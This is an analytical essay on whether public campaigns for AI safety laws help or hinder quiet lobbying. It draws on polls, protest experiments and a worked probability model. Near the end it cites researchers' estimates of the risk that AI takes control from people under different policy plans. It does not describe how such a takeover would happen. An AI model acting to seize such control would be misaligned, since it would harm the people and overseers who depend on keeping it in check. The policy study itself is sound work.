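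The Senate's AI talks in September 2026 are the best test so far. The senators had started work before an Anthropic researcher's resignation made AI safety front-page news, and the talks stalled after Trump came out against limits on AI. Bazelon and Yglesias would have predicted roughly this, though the alarm came from inside the industry. It is also hard to see how the senators could have kept their bill obscure, since they were discussing a power to block the products of some of the richest companies in the world, and those companies were already commenting on the draft. Unlike an incident-reporting rule, a licensing law probably couldn't pass unnoticed, whatever campaigners did.

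Quiet work also erodes public trust. Transformer argues that people on all sides are suspicious of the AI safety community because of its preference for "Secret Congress" methods. It quotes a former Biden official who told Politico that Silicon Valley sees effective altruists as just to the right of the progressive senator Elizabeth Warren, while the left in Washington thinks they "are the devil".

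### Has AI safety become partisan?

The researcher doubted that anyone could interest a large part of the public in AI risk without making it controversial. Elmore had predicted that AI would become political whether or not campaigners got involved, and the researcher replied that people kept asserting this without arguing for it.

American opinion on AI in 2026 is divided on some questions, but regulation has support in both parties. Labow reports that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans want the government to put a high priority on keeping AI under human control. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,330 adults that spring, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities in both parties. *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported support across parties for a federal AI agency and for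 tests designed by the government. *Common Ground 2026* (Voice of the People, 2026) found that large majorities of both parties in 11 competitive states and 28 competitive congressional districts wanted such an agency and mandatory tests for AI that makes critical decisions.

The gaps are wider on pace and on dealing with other countries. The table also includes a May poll of voters by Fox News and a March one by Napolitan News Service (2026).

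| View | Democrats | Republicans | Poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | Labow |
| AI policy should put protecting the public first | 83% | 77% | Fox News |
| The US should coordinate with other countries on AI rules | about 60% | about 40% | Fox News |
| Light regulation is a bigger risk than losing the lead to China | 42% | 48% | Napolitan News Service |

In March, Republicans were slightly more worried than Democrats about letting companies develop AI with little regulation, but by September they were much less likely to say that AI was moving too fast. The poll questions differ too much to prove a trend, but between the two polls Republicans heard a president from their own party argue against slowing down.

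Polls differ on which party benefits from AI as an issue. In mid-September, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a small Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena poll. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gave the Democrats a significant advantage, and Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) put them ahead by 42% to 29%. The AP-NORC poll, which let people say they trusted neither party, found the two almost level. In the Quinnipiac poll, 29% of voters picked neither party on AI, more than on any of the other six issues, which suggests that these voters don't have a settled party line on it.

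Among politicians, too, the partisan divide has so far mostly affected proposals to stop or slow AI development, and has had little effect on proposals for testing. The Kill Switch Act, the FRONTIER Act and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill all have sponsors from both parties. In the two main legislative votes on frontier AI in 2025, only one New York state senator opposed the RAISE Act, and only one US senator voted to keep the ban on state AI laws. Nancy Pelosi opposed SB 1047 and Elon Musk supported it, the reverse of what a party divide would suggest. But Sanders, Casar and Slotkin, who have called for a ban or a pause, all sit with the Democrats.

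Elmore was right that campaigners didn't start the partisan divide over AI. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, before any large public campaign existed. Officials and advisers had produced that order with little pressure from voters, so working quietly didn't protect it. Campaigners may still have made the divide worse by finding their first sponsors for a ban on the left. Republicans also viewed AI more favourably to begin with. In an undated poll, Navigator Research's *Views of AI and Data Centers*, favourable views of AI outnumbered unfavourable ones by 17 points among Republicans and by two among Democrats, a smaller partisan gap than on most issues.

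Another reason the researcher feared controversy was that cryonics and molecular nanotechnology had both attracted a popular following early on, and many mainstream scientists came to regard them with hostility. Concern about AI risk has not met the same hostility, since some of the most eminent AI scientists and the heads of the largest AI companies now issue the warnings themselves.

### Data centres and other popular causes

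Voters are much angrier about data centres than about superintelligence, so campaigners are tempted to take up that issue. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, told Transformer that he opposes building a popular movement. Data-centre moratoriums and child-safety laws attract many supporters, and he expects a movement that takes up everyone's complaints to eventually stop demanding action on extinction risk. He also thinks the AI safety community's main assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague sympathy for regulation, and that a clumsy campaign could ruin both.

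Alex McCoy of the campaign group Humans First replies that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that organised groups will decide what the laws cover. He argues that if people worried about extinction stay out, the laws won't address it. John Sherman, who runs the non-profit GuardRail Now, wants to take "side roads" to the same destination, starting with parents and people who live near data centres. *Proceed with Caution* (Whittaker, 2026) gives their case some support with a survey of 1,000 voters, who worried most about immediate risks to themselves and their families.

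Campaigns over data centres in Ohio and Texas have so far led to limits on the buildings but not to any rule about AI safety. Leicht would say he expected this. But there is no sign that the campaigns hurt safety bills, which stalled in Congress over state laws, China and the president.

Sanders's career suggests that anger at the AI industry can lead to support for more ambitious measures. A populist senator who has attacked billionaires for decades, he became the main sponsor of the most ambitious AI bill in Congress, a ban on superintelligence. But a private conversation may have helped persuade him. In February 2026, seven months before he unveiled the ban, he met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known writers on extinction from AI, at their institute in Berkeley.

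Merging a safety campaign with the data-centre movement could also make AI safety more partisan, and safety bills need votes from both parties to pass the Senate. By Newsweek's ratings, the parties in Congress divide much more over data centres than over AI safety, and the AP-NORC poll shows the public divided by party over AI's environmental harm.

### Rules that block better rules

Campaigners may also win a law that makes a better one harder to pass. Mikhail Samin, an AI safety advocate, described how this could happen in *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative*. Suppose politicians become convinced that the problem with AI is people tricking chatbots into helping with biological weapons. They pass a law against that, and OpenAI spends $2 billion on making its models harder to trick and is then allowed to build more powerful ones. An advocate who now says that the models must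 not be built at all, for a reason nobody had mentioned, has to persuade the same politicians again. Some of them backed the first law because they expected economic benefits from AI once companies complied. Samin has since added notes saying that he changed his mind and that the post doesn't fully represent his views.

His argument applies to anyone who argues for AI rules without mentioning extinction, and insiders do this at least as often as campaigners. One example is the joint submission that named no risks, which CeSIA refused to sign. Leahy and Gabe had a related complaint about the investors, politicians and AI safety researchers they talked to about a moratorium. They said too many of them wanted AI progress to stop but asked only for what seemed feasible, for fear of losing credibility. A public campaign about extinction at least avoids this problem, but one about jobs or children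 does not.

One reply to Samin was that even a flawed law gets people used to treating AI as an unsafe industry that needs oversight. The commenter supposed an 80% chance that AI advances slowly enough for imperfect rules to help, and a 50% chance that the rules would then work, so they would save the world in 40% of cases. The commenter compared this with a more direct strategy that works 5% of the time at any speed of progress. With these success rates, imperfect rules are more likely to succeed unless the chance of slow progress is below 10%. But the calculation treats the two strategies as alternatives and leaves out Samin's point that imperfect rules may lower the chances of getting strict ones later.

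The American testing system of June 2026, which seems to cover only hacking, is the sort of rule he worried about. But it doesn't seem to have satisfied anyone, since within three months senators were discussing a broader power to block unsafe models. Clauses that override state law, like those in the FRONTIER Act as introduced and the Klobuchar draft, are a clearer threat. A campaign that demands federal action without saying what kind makes a weak law with such a clause more likely.

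Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, worries about lock-in for a different reason. He expects AI to become extremely powerful but argues against comprehensive regulation for now, because he thinks nobody yet knows enough about the technology to write good rules and bad ones would be hard to remove. The cost thresholds in current bills illustrate his concern. Figures from the research group Epoch AI in 2023 implied that the cost of training a model to a given level of ability fell by a factor of about 3.3 each year. At that rate, if a system costs $1 billion to train today, an equally capable one would cost about $92 million in two years, and a bill that covers only systems costing over $100 million would not apply to it.

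Congress could deal with that problem by letting a regulator adjust the threshold. Laws also don't always stay in place. Companies got parts of Dodd-Frank weakened, and the laws most likely to survive are those that big companies have adapted to. Waiting has risks too, because legislators tend to act fast and think less after a disaster. Congress passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks of the September 2001 attacks. If Ball is right that hasty rules are dangerous, people who expect an AI disaster have a reason to get careful rules drafted before one happens.

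### Alarm that starts a race

When advocates warn that AI is dangerous, governments also learn that it is powerful. Samin expected intelligence agencies to pay ten times more attention to what AI can do than to why it is risky. If a government learns that a model could break into any computer, it may decide to get that model before anyone else does.

Richard Ngo, an independent researcher who used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, uses the term "pessimization" for when efforts produce the opposite of their aim. In his account, early AI safety advocates warned of the danger without offering people much to do about it, and some who heard them founded the companies now racing to build the technology. OpenAI is the usual example, since the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* partly motivated its founding.

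*Superintelligence* was a bestseller, but OpenAI's founders were a few rich, well-connected people of the kind insiders try to reach, so the episode is at least as much a warning about elite persuasion as about mass campaigns. *Pessimization is just ordinary failure* argues that ordinary causes explain most such cases and that a special word for them adds little. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, a commenter replying to Ngo accepted that public advocacy has risks but pointed out that one could tell a similar story in which the cautious researchers cause the disaster.

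In a separate online discussion, PauseAI's founder answered the worry about a race more simply, arguing that once ChatGPT had become one of the fastest-growing apps in history and investors had put billions into its rivals, people knew AI was powerful without hearing it from protesters. This seems right about the big governments, since Trump and Johnson talk about beating China rather than anything they heard from protesters.

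However, alarm does not necessarily make people want to slow down. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, summarises a Politico poll in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. The same people were split on whether slowing down and perhaps falling behind other countries would be acceptable, and Trump's voters were especially keen to stay ahead. The government's reaction to Mythos was similarly mixed. Under the June order, officials test an advanced model for dangerous abilities and also share it with federal agencies.

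Campaigners can reduce the risk by choosing their examples carefully. A commenter in the discussion that PauseAI's founder joined suggested comparing superintelligence to an engineered virus, which a country could hardly use to defend itself or deter an enemy. That comparison gives generals much less reason to want superintelligence than a story about AI that can hack everything does.

### Do extreme campaigners discredit moderate ones?

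Advocates of a transparency law may lose support if the public associates them with people who want to ban superintelligence or who block roads. Or they may look reasonable by comparison, as Elmore hoped. Sociologists call the more extreme part of a movement its radical flank, and several experiments have tested whether it helps or hurts the rest of the movement.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, varied an activist group's aims and tactics separately. About 1,100 people read about an invented animal rights group. Some read that it wanted better conditions on farms and less meat-eating, and others that it wanted a complete end to the use of animals. The group was also described as either marching peacefully or blocking traffic and dousing meat lorries with blood and entrails. Everyone then read the same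 description of a second, moderate group and said how much they supported it. Another 1,650 or so people did the same with climate groups, where the radical aim was to end all use of fossil fuels within a year and the radical tactics included throwing stones and bottles at the cars of oil company staff.

In both experiments, radical tactics by one group raised support for a more moderate group by about 0.14 standard deviations, because people saw the moderates as less extreme and identified with them more. Radical aims made no detectable difference to support for the moderates. Radical aims and radical tactics both reduced support for the group that adopted them. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics reduced that group's support by about four times as much as they raised support for the moderates.

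Most AI protesters combine a radical aim with peaceful tactics. If these results carry over to them, a loud demand for a ban neither helps nor harms the people asking for licences. That would count against both Elmore's theory and the claim that PauseAI spoils the insiders' reputation. However, campaigners who demand a ban do lose support for themselves, so the people whom Leahy and Gabe criticised had some reason to worry about their own credibility.

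*The activist's dilemma* (2020) seems at first to contradict this. Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff ran six experiments, with 3,399 participants according to Psyciencia. They described more and less extreme protests by movements on the left and the right, including animal rights activists and opponents of abortion. When protesters blocked highways or vandalised property, people thought them immoral, felt less connection with them and supported the movement less. In five of the six experiments, people also became less favourable to the cause, largely regardless of their earlier views.

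The two sets of results are mostly compatible because they measure different things. Feinberg and colleagues asked participants about the movement whose members had behaved badly. Simpson and colleagues also found that such behaviour hurt the group responsible, but it helped a separate group that had not behaved that way. The results do conflict on support for the cause itself, which fell in most of Feinberg's 2020 experiments but not in Simpson's 2022 ones. Simpson's participants had also read about a respectable group working for the same cause, which may have made up for the damage.

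Both designs omit important real-world conditions. Ozden, in *Feinberg et al., 2020*, points out that everyone in such an experiment reads about a protest, whereas in real life an extreme protest reaches far more people than a polite one. An extreme protest may therefore put off each viewer but still help the cause more by drawing attention to it. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge a bias in the other direction. Their participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which makes a contrast more likely, and no opponent argued that the two groups were the same.

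Later studies mostly support the helpful effect. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues showed people fake newspaper articles about protests. A radical flank raised support for moderates in a dispute over university catering in Britain, but in an American study about fracking it only lowered support for the radicals. A survey of about 1,400 people examined a real protest, Just Stop Oil's week of blocking the M25 motorway around London in November 2022. Two weeks later, people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil identified more with Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, and supported it more.

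Moderates benefit only if the public can tell the groups apart, and AI safety groups are small and little known. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack, but opponents can now cite it to link peaceful campaigners to violence. The Center for AI Safety had earlier parted ways with Sherman, its new director of public engagement, after clips showed him saying that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He later said he regretted those words.

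Transformer argues that organised campaigns make such attacks less likely because they give frightened people something lawful to do. It also argues that decades of climate activism did not bring a matching rise in violence against oil executives. None of the experiments tested whether campaigns make attacks less likely, and all measured the opinions of ordinary people. A senator's adviser deciding whether to meet an AI safety group may be less forgiving than the public.

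## How does each view change the value of advocacy?

A campaign can push officials to act but also alienate some of them. Whether it helps on balance depends largely on what the officials would have achieved without it. A small calculation shows where the two camps disagree. Its numbers are only illustrative, because nobody has measured the probabilities involved.

### A worked example

Suppose campaigners want Congress to pass a licensing law for the most advanced AI. Five numbers decide whether a campaign makes that more likely:

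- *w* is the chance that the key officials are willing to back the law.
- *a* is the chance that willing officials get it passed without public pressure.
- *b* is the chance that willing officials get it passed with public pressure.
- *s* is the chance that the campaign creates pressure.
- *h* is the willingness that pressure destroys through backlash.

Without a campaign, the law passes with probability *wa*, because officials must be willing and then succeed. If a campaign creates pressure, the probability becomes (*w* − *h*)*b*; otherwise it stays at *wa*. The campaign therefore changes the chance of passage by *s*[(*w* − *h*)*b* − *wa*].

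Both camps could agree that officials are 60% likely to be willing, that the campaign has a 10% chance of creating pressure, and that willing officials under pressure would succeed 30% of the time. They would disagree about how often willing officials succeed without pressure and how much the pressure would reduce goodwill.

| | Officials need pressure | Officials can act alone |
|---|---|---|
| Officials are willing (*w*) | 60% | 60% |
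| Willing officials succeed without pressure (*a*) | 5% | 25% |
| Willing officials succeed with pressure (*b*) | 30% | 30% |
| Campaign creates pressure (*s*) | 10% | 10% |
| Willingness lost to backlash (*h*) | 5 points | 15 points |
| Law passes if there is no campaign | 3% | 15% |
| Law passes if a campaign creates pressure | 16.5% | 13.5% |
| **Effect of the campaign** | **+1.35 points** | **−0.15 points** |

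The campaign breaks even when *h* = *w*(1 − *a*/*b*). If officials need pressure, the break-even loss is 50 points, so the campaign does harm only if backlash destroys more than five-sixths of their willingness. If they can act alone, the break-even loss is 10 points, so the campaign does harm if backlash destroys more than a sixth of it.

Backlash also does less damage if the law had little chance without a campaign. If officials need pressure to act, that chance is 3%, so a 10% risk of a backlash that turns every official against the law lowers its chance by only 0.3 percentage points. If officials can act without pressure, the same risk lowers it by 1.5 points. People who think quiet work is nearly hopeless therefore have little to fear from backlash, which may be why they tend to be relaxed about it.

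The chance of creating pressure, *s*, affects how much advocacy helps or hurts, but not which of the two it does. Doubling *s* to 20% would double the gain to 2.7 points if officials need pressure, and double the loss to 0.3 points if they don't.

### Receptive officials make pressure more valuable

In the example, pressure is worth more when officials are more likely to be willing, although advocates of insider work often argue that pressure is unnecessary because officials are already receptive. If officials are 80% likely to be willing instead of 60%, the campaign's gain rises from 1.35 to 1.85 points where they need pressure, and its loss shrinks from 0.15 to 0.05 points where they don't. Each extra point of willingness adds *s*(*b* − *a*) to the value of the campaign, an amount that is positive whenever pressure helps willing officials at all.

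Pressure loses value only if willing officials can also win without it. With a backlash of 5 points, the campaign would do harm only if those officials succeeded more than 27.5% of the time without pressure, which is nearly as often as they would with it.

The signatures ControlAI has collected are therefore evidence about *w*, and they don't show that pressure is unnecessary. The Senate talks of September 2026 are better evidence about *a*. The senators drafting an AI safety bill were willing but could not get it introduced before the election. For modest measures, *a* is probably much higher, since California passed its transparency law without a mass campaign.

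A campaign for one measure can also affect another. Suppose the left-hand column describes a licensing law and the right-hand column describes a reporting rule that officials could pass alone. A campaign that raised the chance of licensing by 1.35 percentage points and lowered the chance of the reporting rule by 0.15 points would be worthwhile unless the reporting rule was more than nine times as valuable as licensing. Someone who thinks licensing is far more valuable should therefore support the campaign, while someone who thinks licensing can't work should not.

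Insider work can be either what economists call a complement to public pressure or a substitute for it. Having more of one complement makes the other more valuable, as with printers and ink, while having more of one substitute makes the other less valuable, as with buses and trains.

Briefings that make officials more willing to act complement a public campaign. If officials need pressure, raising their willingness by ten points adds only half a point to the law's chances while the public is quiet, but three points once there is pressure. Work that helps officials win without public pressure is a substitute for a campaign. For example, an adviser might persuade a company to drop its opposition, or a committee chair to schedule a vote. If that raised officials' chance of winning without pressure (*a*) from 5% to 25% and backlash stayed at 5 points, the campaign's gain would fall from 1.35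 points to 0.15.

Drafting usually helps whether or not there is pressure. If a better draft doubled both *a* and *b*, it would also double the value of the campaign. So an organisation that drafts bills and runs campaigns, as ControlAI does, isn't necessarily working against itself.

### Campaigns that fail, and campaigns that persuade

The formula includes backlash only when a campaign creates pressure, but a campaign can annoy officials without persuading any voters. A commenter on *Where I am donating in 2024* (2024), a review by the donor Michael Dickens, said PauseAI had made false claims that would lead anyone with some knowledge of cybersecurity to dismiss everything else it said. PauseAI's global leadership edited the claims after a conversation with the commenter, who still thought donations to the American branch did more harm than good.

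Backlash can also be negative, meaning that pressure makes officials more willing to act. They may start to take a danger seriously because their constituents do, and Charbel-Raphael found that press coverage of AI risk had made many officials easier to reach. The table shows the campaign's effect, in percentage points, when one assumption is changed at a time.

| Assumption | Officials need pressure | Officials can act alone |
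|---|---|---|
| As in the original example | +1.35 | −0.15 |
| No backlash | +1.50 | +0.30 |
| Pressure adds 10 points of willingness | +1.80 | +0.60 |
| Failed campaigns also cost 5 points of willingness | +1.13 | −1.28 |

Failed campaigns matter a great deal if officials can act alone. The campaign fails to create pressure nine times in ten, so a small loss of goodwill from each failure adds up to far more than a large loss from the one success. Even if successful pressure caused no backlash, a loss of about 1.3 points of willingness from each failure would cancel the campaign's benefit. The damage from failed campaigns is a better argument for caution than the fear that a successful one will make AI a partisan issue.

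It is unclear whether failed campaigns lose goodwill. Most of the recent American protests that Gethin and Pons studied had little effect in either direction, and a senator may never notice a march of 300 people. Insiders can waste goodwill too, as Charbel-Raphael risked doing with his early "bazooka" meetings.

### If the law is worse, or late

In the example so far, every version of the law is equally good. But critics of campaigns expect public pressure to produce cruder laws than quiet negotiation would. Even then, the campaign is worthwhile if the law passed under pressure is worth more than *wa*/[(*w* − *h*)*b*] times as much as the law officials would have passed quietly.

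If officials need public pressure to act, that fraction is 18%. A clumsy law worth a fifth as much as the ideal one would justify the campaign, because the ideal one would hardly ever pass. If officials can act without pressure, the fraction is 111%, so the law passed under pressure would have to be better than the one they would pass quietly. It could be better. Companies spent six months persuading New York's governor to weaken the RAISE Act while few voters were watching, and more public attention might have kept some of the provisions they got removed.

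If advocacy leads to a harmful law, the campaign does damage by succeeding. One reader of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, worried that if AI became the main issue in a presidential election, the candidate with the simplest proposal would win the argument. The reader thought the simplest proposal was for the government to take over the AI companies. Someone who fears a government with sole control of superintelligence might consider a takeover worse than no law.

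Plan A, the scenario's own plan, would be hard to reduce to a slogan. Besides slowing research, it would make AI developers publish how they train their models, let other companies and countries catch up, and require the destruction of new data centres if the deal collapsed, so that nobody could use them to race ahead. A public movement could demand a slowdown, but it would depend on negotiators to secure the other measures.

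A law loses value if it comes late, just as it does if it is badly drafted. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign took three and a half years to win a climate law. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, said in July 2026 that AI would probably take over all of AI research by the end of 2028, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026) of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. In November, his group moved its forecasts even earlier. Suppose only 40% of laws won by public pressure arrived in time to matter, while all laws won quietly did. A public campaign would still be worthwhile if officials need pressure, because 40% is above the 18% needed. But if the resulting law was also only half as good, it would be worth 20% of the quiet version, which is barely enough.

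The cost of the law also matters. Jason Green-Lowe led the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington group that lobbied Congress for AI safety rules. In 2025 he estimated that a strict regime for all frontier developers would cost the government about $60 million a year and the industry about $1 billion a year, less than 1% of its revenue. He compared this with a 0.1% chance of preventing a billion deaths. If each life is valued at a deliberately low $1 million, that chance is worth $1 trillion, or nearly a thousand years of the regime's costs.

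The 0.1% is an assumption, but on Green-Lowe's figures the regime would pay for itself even if it reduced the yearly risk of such a catastrophe by only about one in a million. The comparison doesn't apply to a pause, because his billion covers only compliance, and the main loss from a pause would be the medicines and economic growth that more advanced AI would have produced in the meantime.

### Good ideas and the power to pass them

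Green-Lowe's formula for what AI governance work achieves is *Q* × *P*, where *Q* is the quality of the movement's ideas and *P* is the power of its advocacy. So if *P* is close to zero, even excellent ideas do almost no good. He thinks the movement has plenty of "orphaned" policies, which researchers have worked out in detail but nobody is promoting in Congress.

He illustrates the problem with a congressional staffer who works 3,000 hours a year. Splitting that time evenly among six policy areas leaves 500 hours for technology. If technology covers perhaps 20 topics, including AI, and AI might include 25 proposals, the staffer can spend about an hour a year on each proposal, and less in practice because of phone calls. A typical staffer with a politics degree can't make sense of a technical AI policy in that time, so someone has to explain it in person.

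A 10% improvement in *Q* raises the product by exactly as much as a 10% improvement in *P*, so the formula alone doesn't favour advocacy over research. Green-Lowe's case depends on the further claim that *P* is small enough to double easily while *Q* is already high. He may be right about transparency and audits, which are well understood, but the text of an enforceable international ban is much less settled. If a policy would do harm, *Q* is negative and more powerful advocacy makes things worse.

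*P* also combines everything the worked example separates. A briefing that convinces a senator and many angry phone calls would both raise it. Most of the advocacy Green-Lowe describes consists of meetings on Capitol Hill, so his argument is mainly about whether to hire researchers or persuaders. People who agree with him can still disagree about whether the persuaders should talk to voters or officials.

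### How neglected is advocacy?

Green-Lowe searched the websites and LinkedIn pages of American AI governance organisations and counted 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. He sorted people mostly by job title and left out the ten staff of his own organisation, CAIP, because it was running out of money. Counting all ten as advocates would lower the ratio to about 3.1. The ratio was still almost three to one when he assumed that researchers spent a tenth of their time on advocacy and were half as good at it as professionals.

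He compares the field to a building site with one carpenter and five surveyors. Surveyors are useful because they make carpenters more productive, so their value depends on how many carpenters there are. With only one, it would be better to retrain a surveyor as a carpenter, even if that took six months. The analogy fits research that helps someone make a case to Congress, but it fits less well when research could show that the policy itself is a mistake, for instance by finding that a proposed rule would make AI more dangerous.

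In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, Charbel-Raphael uses the same ratio to argue that extra effort does more good in advocacy. He wants at least as many advocates as researchers, perhaps three times as many, and he wants funders to judge AI governance work by how many minds it changes. That is a sensible test of whether officials are becoming more willing to act, but it would miss a campaign that changed nobody's mind and still made it politically risky for a senator to ignore what she already believed.

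Dickens reached a similar conclusion from a wider survey. His September 2025 report for the research group Rethink Priorities, *AI safety landscape and strategic gap*, identified 77 organisations and found that communication and the kind of advocacy that gets policies adopted were neglected. Two months later, in *Where I Am Donating in 2025*, he wrote that he wants a global ban on superintelligence until someone can prove it safe, though he thinks campaigning for one will probably fail. He also expects moderate regulation and technical research to fail, and considers campaigning the least bad plan available.

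He says of this ranking of the plans, "I don't have a strong argument for why I believe this." He also wrote *Do Protests Work*, so his view of the protest evidence and his choice of charities are not independent. He gave $40,000 to PauseAI's American branch, partly for its protests and partly because it organised letters to Congress, which he thought nobody else was doing.

Dickens says he prefers political advocacy to protests in the abstract. But donors find political advocacy hard to judge, because lobbyists have reasons to be secretive and their results are rarely visible. He would rather fund an inexperienced lobbyist who talks openly about extinction than an experienced one whose manoeuvres he can't follow. A donor who thinks lobbying is better on average but can't tell good lobbyists from bad ones may therefore still fund public campaigns.

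If each additional dollar or person achieves less than the last, neglect makes a cause more attractive. Dickens suggests, in a passage about animal welfare, that the value of an extra dollar may be inversely proportional to the money already invested. If research and advocacy mattered equally, one more advocate would then be worth 3.6 times as much as one more researcher. However, public pressure may work only above some threshold, in which case neglect can make extra advocacy less useful. If a representative ignores the first 500 calls and responds to the next 500, a campaign that can pay for only 300 achieves nothing unless enough other people call too.

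The counts are also from 2025. Groups that want stronger AI regulation spent more than $40 million on the 2026 elections, so money for persuasion is less scarce than it was. Most of that spending went on advertising for and against candidates, which leaves letter-writing and local organising nearly as neglected as before.

### ControlAI's 10%

ControlAI has given the most specific estimate of what funding could achieve. In 2026 it put the chance of an international ban on superintelligence at about 10% with roughly $50 million a year, and about 30% with $500 million a year. The $50 million would pay for around 18 people to brief Congress, teams in the other G7 countries, and some $16 million of advertising, so that budget covers insider work and briefing campaigns as well as public advocacy.

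ControlAI says the probabilities are based mostly on gut feeling. Two of the appeal's writers guessed separately, and both arrived at about 10%. One of them first tried multiplying the chances of clearing each obstacle, but stopped because adding more obstacles always lowered the answer. ControlAI took the figure out of the title after readers objected. One reader had asked why the larger budget should bring a 30% chance and not 3% or 0.3%.

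The appeal lists six conditions:

1. ControlAI keeps a good internal culture while growing very fast.
2. Its lower estimates of what money can buy, such as views per advertising dollar, turn out to be right.
3. The approach works at this scale, and donors keep paying if a ban takes longer than a year.
4. The issue becomes one of the ten most salient in the United States and in two or three other major countries.
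5. Governments that support a ban understand why it is needed, so that they don't settle for something ineffective.
6. The major powers join the ban, or its supporters are strong enough to deter those that don't.

For all six conditions to have a 10% chance of holding together, each needs a chance of about 68% once the earlier ones have held. If each had a 50% chance, the combined chance would be 1.6%. Even 68% seems generous for the fourth condition, since at most 3% of American voters named AI or data centres as their top issue in 2026, and for the sixth, which depends on governments that ControlAI can't lobby.

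ControlAI expects to grow from 180,000 email subscribers to two million within a year, and about 2% of its subscribers act on each request to write to a lawmaker. At that rate, two million subscribers would send about 40,000 messages per request. *Writing Your Representatives* estimated that changing one outcome in Congress takes about 2.2 million messages, so ControlAI would need to send about 55 requests, roughly one a week for a year, even if every subscriber were American and the response rate never fell.

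ControlAI argues that it can manage with less money than other campaigns because it has hardly any natural opponents. The two sides of the American abortion debate spent about $400 million in 2024, largely to cancel each other out, whereas almost nobody favors human extinction. But AI companies can oppose a ban without defending extinction. They only have to persuade lawmakers that the danger is remote or that China will build superintelligence anyway, and a ban would give them a strong reason to spend heavily on doing so.

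Taken at face value, ControlAI's numbers imply steeply diminishing returns. The first $50 million a year buys a 10% chance of a ban, at $5 million per percentage point, and the next $450 million buys 20 more points, at $22.5 million each. A three-year campaign would cost three times as much per point. The 10% also includes any chance of a ban without ControlAI's campaign. If governments had a 4% chance of agreeing to a ban anyway, the first $50 million a year would add six points.

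The forecast for Plan A, which is less drastic than a permanent ban, shows why that baseline matters. Rodriguez and Cox report that the scenario's authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5–20%. Lawfare reports that Kokotajlo has already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt it. If the true figure is in that range, governments might slow AI down without ControlAI's $50 million, and a donor who credited a 10% chance entirely to the money would be overpaying.

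### What is political will worth?

Passing a law is only useful if it makes a disaster less likely. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research who co-wrote *AI 2040*, has estimated how much political will might reduce the risk that AI takes control from people. He put the risk at around 45% under what he calls Plan D, which resembles the present, with about ten people at each company trying to put safety measures in place. Under Plan A, with an enforced international agreement and a slowdown, he first put it at around 7% and later raised that to about 19%.

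The revision cut the estimated benefit of Plan A from 38 percentage points to 26. On the new figures, Plan A would still remove more than half of the risk, but a campaign that was worth $38 million would now be worth $26 million. Kokotajlo, his co-author, gives roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe under Plan A, and calls even that "playing Russian roulette with everyone".

The 26-point difference in risk probably overstates the effect of political will itself. A world where the United States and China sign and enforce such a deal would probably also have more competent governments and more cautious companies than one where they don't. Some of the difference in risk would come from that competence, so a campaign that forced a reluctant government to sign would reduce the risk by less than that. However, a campaign that fell short of a treaty could still reduce the risk, because there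 are useful steps between Plan D and Plan A.

An American law would be one such step. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, partly because Chinese developers depend so much on American progress that slowing it would slow them too. Suppose, as another guess, that a licensing law raised the chance of Plan A by ten percentage points. If officials need pressure, the campaign in the worked example would reduce the risk of takeover by about 0.035 percentage points, or one chance in 2,800 (1.35% × 10% × 26 points).

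Even that small change is worth about $350 billion if a takeover would kill a billion people and each life is valued at Green-Lowe's $1 million. By the same arithmetic, if officials can act alone, the 0.15-point loss the campaign causes would do about $39 billion of harm. Both sums are far larger than any campaign's budget, so a donor who accepts these stakes should worry much more about whether officials could have won without the campaign than about what it costs.
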